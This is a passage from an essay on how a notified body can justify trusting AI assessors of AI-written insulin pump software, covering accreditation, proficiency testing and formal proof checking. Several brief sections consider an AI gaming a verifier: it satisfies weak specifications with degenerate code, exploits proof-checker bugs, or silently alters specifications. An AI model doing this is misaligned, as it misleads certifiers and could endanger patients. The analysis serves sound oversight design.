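A different objection concerns understanding. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, imagine Carl, who is brilliant at calculating conditional probabilities but can't grasp some of the claims they are about. He can work out that a belief is probable, but Podlaskowski and Smith deny that this justifies him in holding it. They compare him to the standard counterexample to reliabilism, someone whose beliefs are reliably true but who doesn't know that they are. A notified body would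 be in Carl's position if it could do the arithmetic on a supplier's figures for A1 but didn't know what counted as a fault.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree that Carl isn't justified. They think people need to grasp only the nearest few links, because the distant ones hardly affect the result. Podlaskowski and Smith reply that a claim nobody can grasp isn't a reason, so the useful part of the chain is finite. The notified body's staff must therefore at least understand how A1 was tested and whether the test material resembled the pump's software.

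### Errors shared across levels

The fading in the table rests on the assumption that each level depends only on the next one up. Once the notified body knows whether A2 is fit, learning about A3 or A11 must give it no further information about A1. Assessors with a common origin can violate this assumption.

Suppose developers built A1 to A11 from the same base model, which has a 3.8% chance of a flaw that makes all eleven unfit. If it has no such flaw, each assessor has a 99% chance of being fit, independently of the others. Between neighbours, a is still 0.99 and b is still 0.2, and the probability that A1 is fit is still 95%. But these values of a and b now apply to any two assessors, not just neighbours. If the notified body learns that A11 is unfit, the probability that A1 is fit drops to 20%. In the table, where errors were not shared in this way, it was 86.2%.

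So the equation for p still holds, but the influence of the top level no longer fades. The notified body could not detect this by comparing neighbouring assessors, because a and b are the same in both cases. It would have to compare assessors several levels apart. If all the assessors are identical copies doing the same job, a is 1 and b is 0, and the top level's probability passes down unchanged. How close real AI assessors come to this would have to be measured.

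### What makes trust in instruments reasonable

People rely on many devices they don't understand. A doctor may treat a patient based on a laboratory's glucose result while knowing little about the analyser that produced it, and nobody asks for a second analyser to certify the first, then a third to certify the second. Three things make this trust reasonable.

The first is calibration. Technicians run samples with a known glucose concentration through the analyser and check its readings against them. The second is stable behaviour. An analyser that was accurate this morning is probably accurate this afternoon, and regular control samples reveal slow drift. The third is feedback from outcomes. If the analyser reports dangerously low glucose in a patient who seems well, the doctor orders another test. A laboratory that handles hundreds of samples a day gets many chances to notice a problem.

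Calibration can still mislead when the test conditions differ from the conditions of use. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it more often in patients with dark skin. Manufacturers had calibrated many of them mainly on people with lighter skin. Researchers found the error by comparing the readings with blood samples. An independent measurement like this is rarely as easy to get for software.

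Engineers can calibrate AI assessors in a sense, by giving them code with known faults and estimating their miss rates. Glucose concentrations lie on a scale, so an analyser that reads correctly at a low and a high concentration will probably be correct in between, but software faults have no such order. If A1 catches errors in dose arithmetic and in the alarm, that is weak evidence that it will notice when the pump keeps dosing after the sensor fails. The engineers therefore have to test each kind of fault, including kinds that no one has thought of yet.

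A notified body can partly stabilise A1 by freezing it and repeating the same tests every month. Even then, a language model may give different answers to the same question, or change its verdict when someone rewords the instructions. The material A1 assesses also changes. When the manufacturer switches to a new AI designer, for example, A1 may meet faults unlike those in its tests.

Feedback is the hardest of the three to get. A missed fault may stay hidden until a rare combination of events harms a patient, perhaps years after approval. Even then, investigators may blame the sensor or the user. By that time the notified body may have replaced A1 several times.

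How much calibration, stability and feedback an AI assessor can have depends on its job. A tool that checks whether a technical file is complete can have all three. Its developers can remove documents from old files and count how often it notices, its task changes slowly, and reviewers soon notice what it overlooks. An assessor of ordinary programming errors can get fairly quick feedback if the software runs on a test bench every day. An assessor of rare, dangerous faults in dosing code can have some calibration and a frozen version, but very little feedback. A2, which judges such assessors, has even less. People will discover its mistakes only if it approves a bad assessor, that assessor passes a dangerous fault, and someone traces the resulting harm back through both.

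## The case for ending the chain in accreditation bodies

An accreditation body sends assessors to the laboratory that measures a patient's glucose to watch the technicians work, and it can withdraw the laboratory's accreditation if the work is poor. Most certifiers work under the same arrangement, and its defenders think it stops the regress. On their view, the notified body must answer to a higher body for how it chose, tested and used A1, so it doesn't need A2 to vouch for A1. The higher body must answer to others in turn.

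### Who certifies the certifier

Accreditation bodies judge laboratories and certifiers against international standards. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories, such as validated methods and calibrated equipment. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. It requires, for example, that whoever makes the certification decision did not carry out the evaluation. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

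In the EU, Regulation 765/2008 gives the system legal force. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) describes private certifiers that work under a single national accreditation body in each member state. This body makes no profit and acts with public authority. Jacobs, Kuch and their two colleagues all work for Germany's, DAkkS. The British counterpart is UKAS. The regulation forbids a national body to compete with the certifiers it accredits. It also stops most certifiers from seeking a more lenient accreditation body abroad, although manufacturers can still choose among notified bodies.

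| Who answers | To whom | Under which rules | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Certifier | Product law and technical standards | Refusal or withdrawal of the certificate |
| Certifier or laboratory | National accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17065 or 17025 | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of accreditation |
| National accreditation body | Accreditation bodies of other countries, and its own government | ISO/IEC 17011 and, in the EU, Regulation 765/2008 | Loss of recognition abroad, or correction by the government |
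| Regional group of accreditation bodies | The global association | The association's recognition arrangement | Loss of worldwide recognition |

The third row is peer evaluation. Every few years, a team from other countries' accreditation bodies visits the national body, reads its files and accompanies its assessors on inspections of a laboratory or certifier. The team reports to the regional group, European Accreditation in Europe. If the body passes, authorities across the EU must treat its accreditations as equivalent to those of their own national body.

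The top level of this system changed on 1 January 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from the two associations that had run it, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). IAF ceased operations the same day. The two associations had decided to merge in 2019, and according to Hong Kong's accreditation service (HKAS, 2026), their successor was registered in New Zealand in December 2024. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* reports that the new body brings together accreditation bodies and other interested parties from 142 countries, and that one recognition arrangement has replaced the two older ones. Global ACI's committees held their first full round of meetings in Prague in April 2026.

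CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, describes accreditation as "the last level of public control". It overstates the status of the recognition agreements by calling them binding under international law. The signatories are accreditation bodies, many of them private companies, rather than states. Regulation 765/2008, not these agreements, binds EU governments.

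The insulin pump's notified body is assessed differently, but its chain of trust ends in the same kind of way. European Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) notes that the medical device regulations do not use accreditation to demonstrate a notified body's competence. Instead, a national authority assesses the notified body together with experts from the European Commission and other member states, and the national authorities review one another.

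### A circle of peers with something to lose

No higher body oversees Global ACI. Its members are accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another under rules they adopted together. This is the circular case in Agrippa's trilemma, and critics can fairly ask why it is any better than A1 and A2 validating each other.

Defenders answer that the peers have interests and receive information from outside the circle. Once DAkkS recognises the Italian accreditation body, certificates from Italy compete with German ones on equal terms, so German certifiers suffer if the Italians are lax. DAkkS's evaluators therefore have a reason to look for faults, though they also have a reason to be lenient, since Italians may evaluate them next. Complaints, accidents and product tests by government inspectors can also show that an accredited certifier has failed. Two copies of a language model have no such stake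 in the outcome and don't receive reports from injured patients.

Governments and courts provide a further check beyond the peers. An EU member state must monitor its accreditation body, a certifier can appeal against losing its accreditation, and a patient can sue. But a court's judgment ends a dispute because the law makes it final. The American judge Robert Jackson remarked in 1953 that the US Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final. Judges may know very little about dosing software.

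So the defence depends mostly on sanctions. If a notified body could save €50,000 by skipping a check, but would lose €20 million in business and damages if anyone found out, skipping it is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 0.25%. Even a rather inattentive accreditation body can deter that. The argument is good for shortcuts that the notified body knowingly takes, but weaker for A1's blind spots, because the notified body doesn't know about them and so can't be deterred from relying on them. The threat of liability does give it a reason to look for them, if it can do so at a reasonable cost.

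The record of peer evaluation is mixed. European Accreditation quotes a 2014 European Commission staff document in which industry and national authorities complained that accreditation was "varying greatly" across the Union. One cause was that national bodies could pick different standards for the same task. European Accreditation eventually chose one preferred standard for each procedure and made these standards mandatory in April 2023, except where a government publishes a different choice. The accreditation bodies did correct the problem themselves, but it took years, and a common standard doesn't show how many faults the certifiers find.

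The more serious weakness is that a peer evaluator and an accreditation body may both find everything in order even if the certifier followed a procedure that misses dangerous faults. The peer evaluator checks whether the accreditation body followed ISO/IEC 17011, and the accreditation body checks whether the certifier followed ISO/IEC 17065.

### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exposed this weakness on a large scale. It held European approval for breast implants with a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

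The notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, examined PIP's quality system and the design file, which described the approved gel. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and the related paperwork before the auditors came. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or inspect the company's purchasing records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures, inspectors from the French medicines regulator went to the factory and discovered the fraud. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

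The courts found it much harder to decide what the certifier owed the patients. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim. Three years later, in a health insurer's case, it held that a notified body can be liable to patients under German law, and sent that case back for a new hearing.

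French courts also disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has always maintained that PIP deceived it too.

On the European court's reading, the rules did not generally require the checks that would have exposed PIP, so a higher body could have reviewed TÜV Rheinland's audit files and found little to object to. TÜV Rheinland's evidence came almost entirely from PIP itself, and a laboratory analysis of the gel from one implant bought on the open market would have been more useful than all eight visits.

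The sanctions came too late for the patients, since the Paris judgment came eleven years after the discovery. The EU did change its rules, and the Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. Defenders can cite this as evidence that the system improves after failures. But this improvement happened because implants ruptured in patients and surgeons noticed, and a missed fault in a dosing program may never leave such clear evidence.

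PIP committed deliberate fraud, but the file for an AI-designed system can also differ from the actual system without the designer intending it. If A1 reads only the manufacturer's description of the software and its test reports, it is in the same position as the auditors who read PIP's file.

### Samples of known content

Accredited laboratories face a check that looks directly at their results. In proficiency testing, an outside provider sends the same sample to many laboratories, which analyse it and report back. The provider knows what the sample contains, or has a good estimate, and scores each laboratory. A common score is

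z = (x − X)/σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the provider has assigned to the sample, and σ is the spread that the provider considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 calls for action.

Suppose a blood sample has an assigned glucose concentration of 5.0 millimoles per litre and σ is 0.2. A laboratory that reports 5.3 scores 1.5 and passes, while one that reports 5.7 scores 3.5 and has to find out what went wrong. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for laboratories to take part in such comparisons where suitable ones exist, and accreditation bodies look at the scores. The organisations that provide the comparisons can seek accreditation too.

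Cheating is a known problem. A laboratory that recognises a test sample can give it to its best technician, run it several times, or ask another laboratory what it found. For this reason, US law forbids clinical laboratories to send their test samples elsewhere.

AI assessors could have an equivalent. A provider would send every notified body the same pump software, containing faults whose locations only the provider knows. Each body would assess it through its normal process, using its own AI assessor and staff, and the provider would report that body's miss rate and false-alarm rate to its supervising authority. This would test the certifier as it normally works, which a benchmark score from A1's developer does not.

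The material would have to stay secret and change often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already publishes the Software Assurance Reference Dataset, a large collection of programs with documented weaknesses, for testing code-analysis tools. Because the dataset is public, the answers may be in a language model's training data.

The provider would also need to know the right answers independently of the participants. Laboratory schemes sometimes take the assigned value from the participants' own results, such as a robust average. Doing the same with AI assessors could penalize correct verdicts. Suppose 20 notified bodies assess a module in which the pump keeps dosing after its sensor fails, and 18 of their assessors share a blind spot and pass it. If the provider treats the majority verdict as correct, it will record false alarms against the two that found the fault.

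### Measurements that trace back to a physical standard

Laboratories can also show where their measurements come from. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, require an unbroken chain of calibrations from a result back to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at every link. For example, a hospital calibrates its glucose analyser with a solution whose concentration the manufacturer measured by a more accurate method. That method depends on a certified sample of very pure glucose, weighed on a balance whose calibration traces back to the kilogram.

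This chain resembles the chain of assessors, but its errors combine in a known way. If four links have independent uncertainties of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 1.0%, the uncertainty of the result is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.2%. Most of that comes from the 1.0% link, which anyone can identify from the figures.

The calibration chain for mass ends in a definition, which since 2019 has fixed the kilogram through the Planck constant. National institutes turn that definition into an actual mass, some by balancing a weight against an electromagnetic force and others by working out the number of atoms in a silicon sphere. Their results differed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain, and since 2021 they have worked from an agreed consensus value. So even mass measurement ends with peers comparing results. The comparison is a useful check because the methods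 rely on different physics, so their results could differ, as they did here.

Nobody has defined a unit of software faults, so A1's miss rate cannot trace back to a standard in the same way, but part of the insulin pump's assessment can. Engineers can run the pump on a bench, collect the fluid it delivers and weigh it on a calibrated balance. If the pump delivers twice the permitted dose after a certain sequence of readings, the software has a fault, regardless of how A1 and A2 assessed the code. A proficiency-testing provider could confirm each fault in its test material this way before sending it out. The method works only for faults that someone has triggered.

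For software requirements that engineers can state mathematically, a formal proof might take the place of the physical standard. No accreditation body has a comparable reference for the rest of what A1 judges, such as whether the manufacturer's hazard analysis is complete.

### What UKAS and DAkkS require

*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a joint bulletin published by UKAS and DAkkS in March 2026, explains how existing rules apply to certifiers that use AI. It creates no new requirements, and the ISO/IEC standards remain the authority. It complements a June 2025 bulletin in which UKAS went through the standards clause by clause.

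Certifiers must tell their accreditation body about significant changes to their equipment or procedures as early as possible, and UKAS and DAkkS count adopting AI as such a change. In the notification, certifiers must describe what the AI system is for, the data or knowledge behind it, and the technique it uses. They must also state where in the assessment they use the system and how far they rely on it. The accreditation body can then decide whether to carry out an additional assessment.

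UKAS and DAkkS distinguish three degrees of reliance:

- **Purely administrative support** has no effect on any decision about conformity. Translating internal emails is an example. The certifier mainly has to protect confidential information and make sure that staff don't use the tool for other purposes.
- **Advisory or decision support** covers systems that feed into the assessment. Translating a manufacturer's technical documentation belongs here, because a mistranslation could change the result. The certifier needs competent staff, evidence that the system works, and procedures against automation bias.
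- **Any attempt to delegate decisions to AI** runs into a prohibition. Certifiers must not hand the final review and decision on conformity to an AI system "under current accreditation frameworks", however good the system is.

A certifier that uses AI in its evaluations must validate the AI "as a technical resource", much as a laboratory validates a test method. The certifier may also have to check AI results against established procedures, train staff to recognise the AI's errors, and tell prospective customers that it uses AI. UKAS and DAkkS want stricter safeguards where certifiers rely more on AI, and they suggest continuous validation for systems that keep learning while in use.

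This is a sensible reading of the old standards. The validation duty is its most useful part for the regress, because it requires the certifier to have evidence about A1 beyond A1's own output. But UKAS and DAkkS do not say how a certifier should validate a system that looks for faults, which test material to use, or what miss rate is too high. For technical qualities such as accuracy, they refer certifiers to more specialised standards. According to its *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), UKAS plans to add case studies, which may show what accreditation assessors accept in practice.

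The ban on delegating final decisions has the same weakness as the FDA's statement that AI makes no regulatory decisions. In the example of the 200 modules, a qualified person could sign the certificate after an engineer had examined only the 27 that A1 flagged. Formally, A1 would only have given advice, but in effect it would have approved the other 173 modules.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

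The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds further designations for certifiers. These apply to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. The insulin pump would count only if its dosing software were an AI system, not merely written by one.

A certifier that wants to assess such systems applies to its country's notifying authority, a government office. Article 29 of the Act, *Application of A Conformity Assessment Body for Notification*, requires the certifier to describe the work and the types of AI for which it claims competence, and to attach an accreditation certificate if it has one. Without a certificate, it must prove its competence with other documents. Accreditation therefore makes applying easier but is not required. The authority checks the application and notifies the Commission and the other member states,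 which can object. For certifiers that follow the Act's own assessment procedure, European Accreditation has chosen ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, lets a certifier file one application for both the AI Act and a product law such as the Medical Device Regulation, where the product law allows it. It also introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. For example, code AIP 0111 covers AI in medical devices, and AIH 0301 covers generative AI. A body that wanted to certify a pump with an AI dosing system would need the medical code and one for the underlying technology. The codes do not cover any AI that a body uses to do the certifying.

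The amendment also closed a gap that Jacobs and colleagues had described only a week before its publication. The Act lets makers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and some of those procedures involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality system. The amended text requires a quality-system assessment in these cases too. It leaves in place another problem they identified, which is that a product that doesn't need third-party assessment under its own law escapes the high-risk class under this route, even if adding AI has made it more dangerous.

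Designation is running late. The amendment postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reason given in its preamble is delays in setting up national authorities and preparing standards. Notified bodies already designated under a product law may assess high-risk AI in the meantime, if their original designation covered certain basic requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In May 2026, before the amendment passed, Team-NB expected that the procedures for designating medical-device bodies might begin in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and have them assess the devices.

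## The case for ending the chain in a proof checker

Advocates of formal verification would do without A1 wherever they can. Engineers using this method write a requirement in mathematical language and prove that a program meets it. Such proofs used to be too expensive for almost any product, but AI can now write them. A notified body could let an untrusted AI design the pump's software in any way, as long as the AI also supplied a proof that a small program could check. People would have to understand only the small program and the requirement.

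### From specification to checked proof

The short proof about the pump's dose limit, mentioned earlier, shows the steps. Call the limit L.

1. People write the specification: for every possible sequence of sensor readings, the dose sent to the motor is at most L.
2. The AI designer writes the software. Its last instruction replaces the calculated dose d with the smaller of d and L.
3. An AI, perhaps the same one, writes a proof. If d is at most L, the software sends d, which is within the limit. If d is more than L, the software sends L, which is also within the limit.
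4. The proof checker goes through the proof and confirms that each line follows from the definitions or from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A single bad line makes it reject the whole proof.

Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even when finding it takes a great deal. The smallest checkers are a few hundred lines long, so a careful engineer could read one in an afternoon. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because a checker only has to determine whether the proof it receives is valid, not work out for itself whether a program is safe.

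The reliability of the AI that found the proof then hardly matters. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes of language models that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI must try again. A little probability shows why. Let r be the share of the AI's proofs that are valid and e the chance that the checker accepts an invalid one. If the checker accepts every valid proof, the share of accepted proofs that are valid is

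r/(r + (1 − r)e).

The table compares an AI assessor that lets through 20% of invalid proofs with a checker that lets through one in a million. Both rates are illustrative.

| Valid proofs among those submitted | Valid among those accepted, e = 20% | Valid among those accepted, e = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.0% | 99.999995% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 99.99% |

A notified body that relies on an AI assessor has to know how good the proof writer is. If a proof checker verifies each proof instead, even a proof writer that is wrong 99 times out of 100 does little harm. The notified body still needs a reason to trust the checker, but the checker is a short, fixed program that people can study for years.

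### A sorting routine that loses data

A valid proof shows that the software meets its specification, but the specification may not capture what people wanted. Suppose the pump must sort its stored glucose readings, and the engineers specify only that no item in the output may be larger than the next. An AI designer could supply a routine that always returns an empty list. The checker would correctly accept a one-line proof that this routine meets the specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order.

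The engineers might repair the specification by adding conditions. Here are four possible outputs for the input 7, 3, 3:

| Output | In order | Same length as the input | Same values appear | Each value appears equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no | no |
| 3, 3, 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3, 7, 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 3, 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Even if the first three conditions all hold, a routine could still turn a low reading into a high one. Only the condition in the last column rules that out. A human programmer is unlikely to write such a routine by accident, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted might well find one.

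### What the certifier must still trust

Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that could make a checked proof misleading:

- The checker must accept only valid proofs, and its logic must be consistent.
- The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, must do so correctly. This applies to the checker's own code and, if the proof concerns source code, to the pump's code too.
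- The hardware must carry out those instructions in the way the proof assumes.
- The specification must mean what the people who set the requirement meant.

A regulator would also have to accept the checker's output in place of a manual check, which is a matter of tool qualification.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading a program's source code isn't enough to justify trusting it. He described a compiler that recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would see the trick, so he made the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into the new compiler it produces. Thompson could then delete both tricks from the source, and the clean source would still produce a corrupted compiler. In the same way, a corrupted compiler could turn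 a correct proof checker into one that accepts a particular false proof.

David A. Wheeler published his answer, diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose we have a compiler's source code and a suspect binary, the runnable file that supposedly came from it. We first compile the source with an unrelated compiler. The result will differ from the suspect binary, because the two compilers choose different machine instructions, but it should behave the same way. We then use this result to compile the source again. If nothing has been tampered with, the second result matches the suspect binary bit for bit. A hidden trick would show up as a difference unless the unrelated compiler contained a matching one. The method needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, and it can't detect a trick that is still in the source code.

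Another way to deal with the compiler is to prove properties of the machine instructions it produces. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. Any fault the compiler introduces is in the instructions the proof covers. The proof depends on an accurate mathematical description of the processor, but engineers can reuse that description for every other program.

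### A false proof that two checkers accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean's built-in checker, the kernel, accepted the disproof only because of a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda, a separate checker by Chris Bailey, also accepted it. That copy of nanoda was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had since fixed. Lean's developers corrected the kernel within an hour of receiving a reduced example of the bug.

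The computer scientist Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. This fairly describes the record, though there were few errors to catch. An up-to-date nanoda would also have rejected this proof, so the second checker failed because of poor maintenance.

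The case shows a weakness in the formula above, which treats e as fixed. That suits an AI that makes unintentional mistakes, but an AI that looks for bugs in the checker can make e much larger, since it needs only one false proof to be accepted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to, but he considers AI's growing ability to find such bugs reason enough to prove a checker correct.

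The result was con-leche, which Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so this chain ends in an assumption, though nearly all mathematicians make it.

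Nobody has to take Claude's word for the proof about con-leche, because Lean's official kernel, which people originally wrote, checked it. This addresses the concern that it may be circular for an AI to write the checker for AI-written proofs. Bugs in con-leche's compiler could still cause errors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a second version, con-ron, written in another programming language, with a proof that it follows the same checking method. Using two versions is close to Wheeler's idea, since the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

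### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero and has far-reaching consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person 85,000 hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

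The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
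- Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including con-leche and con-ron.

The checkers ran on an exported file, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the proof, and con-leche took just over three. Both accepted the entire exported file, which contained four more theorems, including the corresponding statement for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland ran the checks with an AI programming tool, but he also published the files and commands so others can repeat the checks.

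The method works best in cases like this, because the formal statement is one line long and uses definitions that many experts already knew. Few products have requirements that can be stated so briefly and in such familiar terms.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

For years the standard example of verified software was seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks.

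The proofs cover less than the phrase "123 verified libraries" suggests. Many open-source projects already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states only that the compiled test program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing could never try all those inputs. Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

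The theorems assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They don't cover parts of a library that the tests don't use. Where Claude found and patched bugs first, the theorem applies to the patched code. The theorems show that a library's answers are right only where an assertion checks them. Without such an assertion, a library that never crashed could pass while calculating ten times the correct insulin dose. The seL4 proof shows that the code meets its specification, which is a much stronger property, so the two efforts are not directly comparable.

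In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google team (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove more ambitious properties of the main software library of the messaging service Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on some 26,000 lines of specification and processor description. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read the 26,000 lines in 130 hours, but would need 32,500 hours to read the whole proof. This saves a lot of time, but only if the 26,000 lines are right.

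### Whether AI-written specifications match their intent

The saving shrinks if an AI also writes the specification and nobody can check it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects recent evidence on this. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that verification takes expertise, but they rely mainly on other people's studies.

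In a 2026 benchmark called FaithformBench, for example, Cornish and colleagues gave an AI tool a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement never applies, which makes it easy to prove. A pump specification that began "whenever the sensor reading is both missing and valid" would never apply either. All the specially trained translation tools in the study made silent changes of this kind, and those that were best at translating true statements made the most.

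Tolmach and Klaus also cite these results:

- An AI agent produced Lean statements that compiled for 89.5% of graduate-level problems, but faithful ones for only 60.5%.
- Formal models of real distributed systems scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual code. Asked to model one database, Claude returned more or less the textbook version of the algorithm.
- AI-written specifications in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust programming language, accepted some wrong outputs and rejected some correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

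The last result brings the regress back. If the notified body asks A1 whether the specification is right, it again needs to know A1's miss rate, although A1 now has far less text to read.

Mathematicians have the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines a large release of AI-written mathematics from OpenAI. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said it did. The post also gives an example of a mistake an expert might make. A natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

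Nobody could prove that version, so trying to prove a specification can reveal that it is too strong, but not that it is too weak. The sorting example shows that a weak specification is easier to prove. Reading a specification may also take a lot of work. The statement of one famous classification theorem in algebra depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena reports knowing of nobody who had carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

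*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the problem has no general solution. It proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder for a computer than deciding whether a program will ever finish. It also finds that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. A mismatch like that doesn't prevent certification, because a certifier needs only the formal theorem to be the right one and can ignore the written argument. The general result covers all possible texts, as Rice's theorem covers all programs, but the notified body has only one specification to settle and can ask the engineers what an ambiguous sentence means.

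It can also test the specification before anyone attempts a proof. For the sorting routine, engineers would write some wrong outputs, such as 3, 7, 7, and confirm that the specification excludes them. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype for software teams, divides the work similarly. People review what the software is meant to do, Verus checks a proof that the code does it, and tests cover what the team can't prove.

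### An older dispute about program verification

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of such proofs long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, discussed it, used the result and found no mistake, not because somebody has derived it from axioms. The three thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They also expected specifications to be about as complicated as the programs, and saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original.

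Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, titled his reply "A political pamphlet from the middle ages". Other defenders answered that a machine could do the dull checking. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection. He argued that a proof is about an abstract program, and that no proof can guarantee the physical process of running it.

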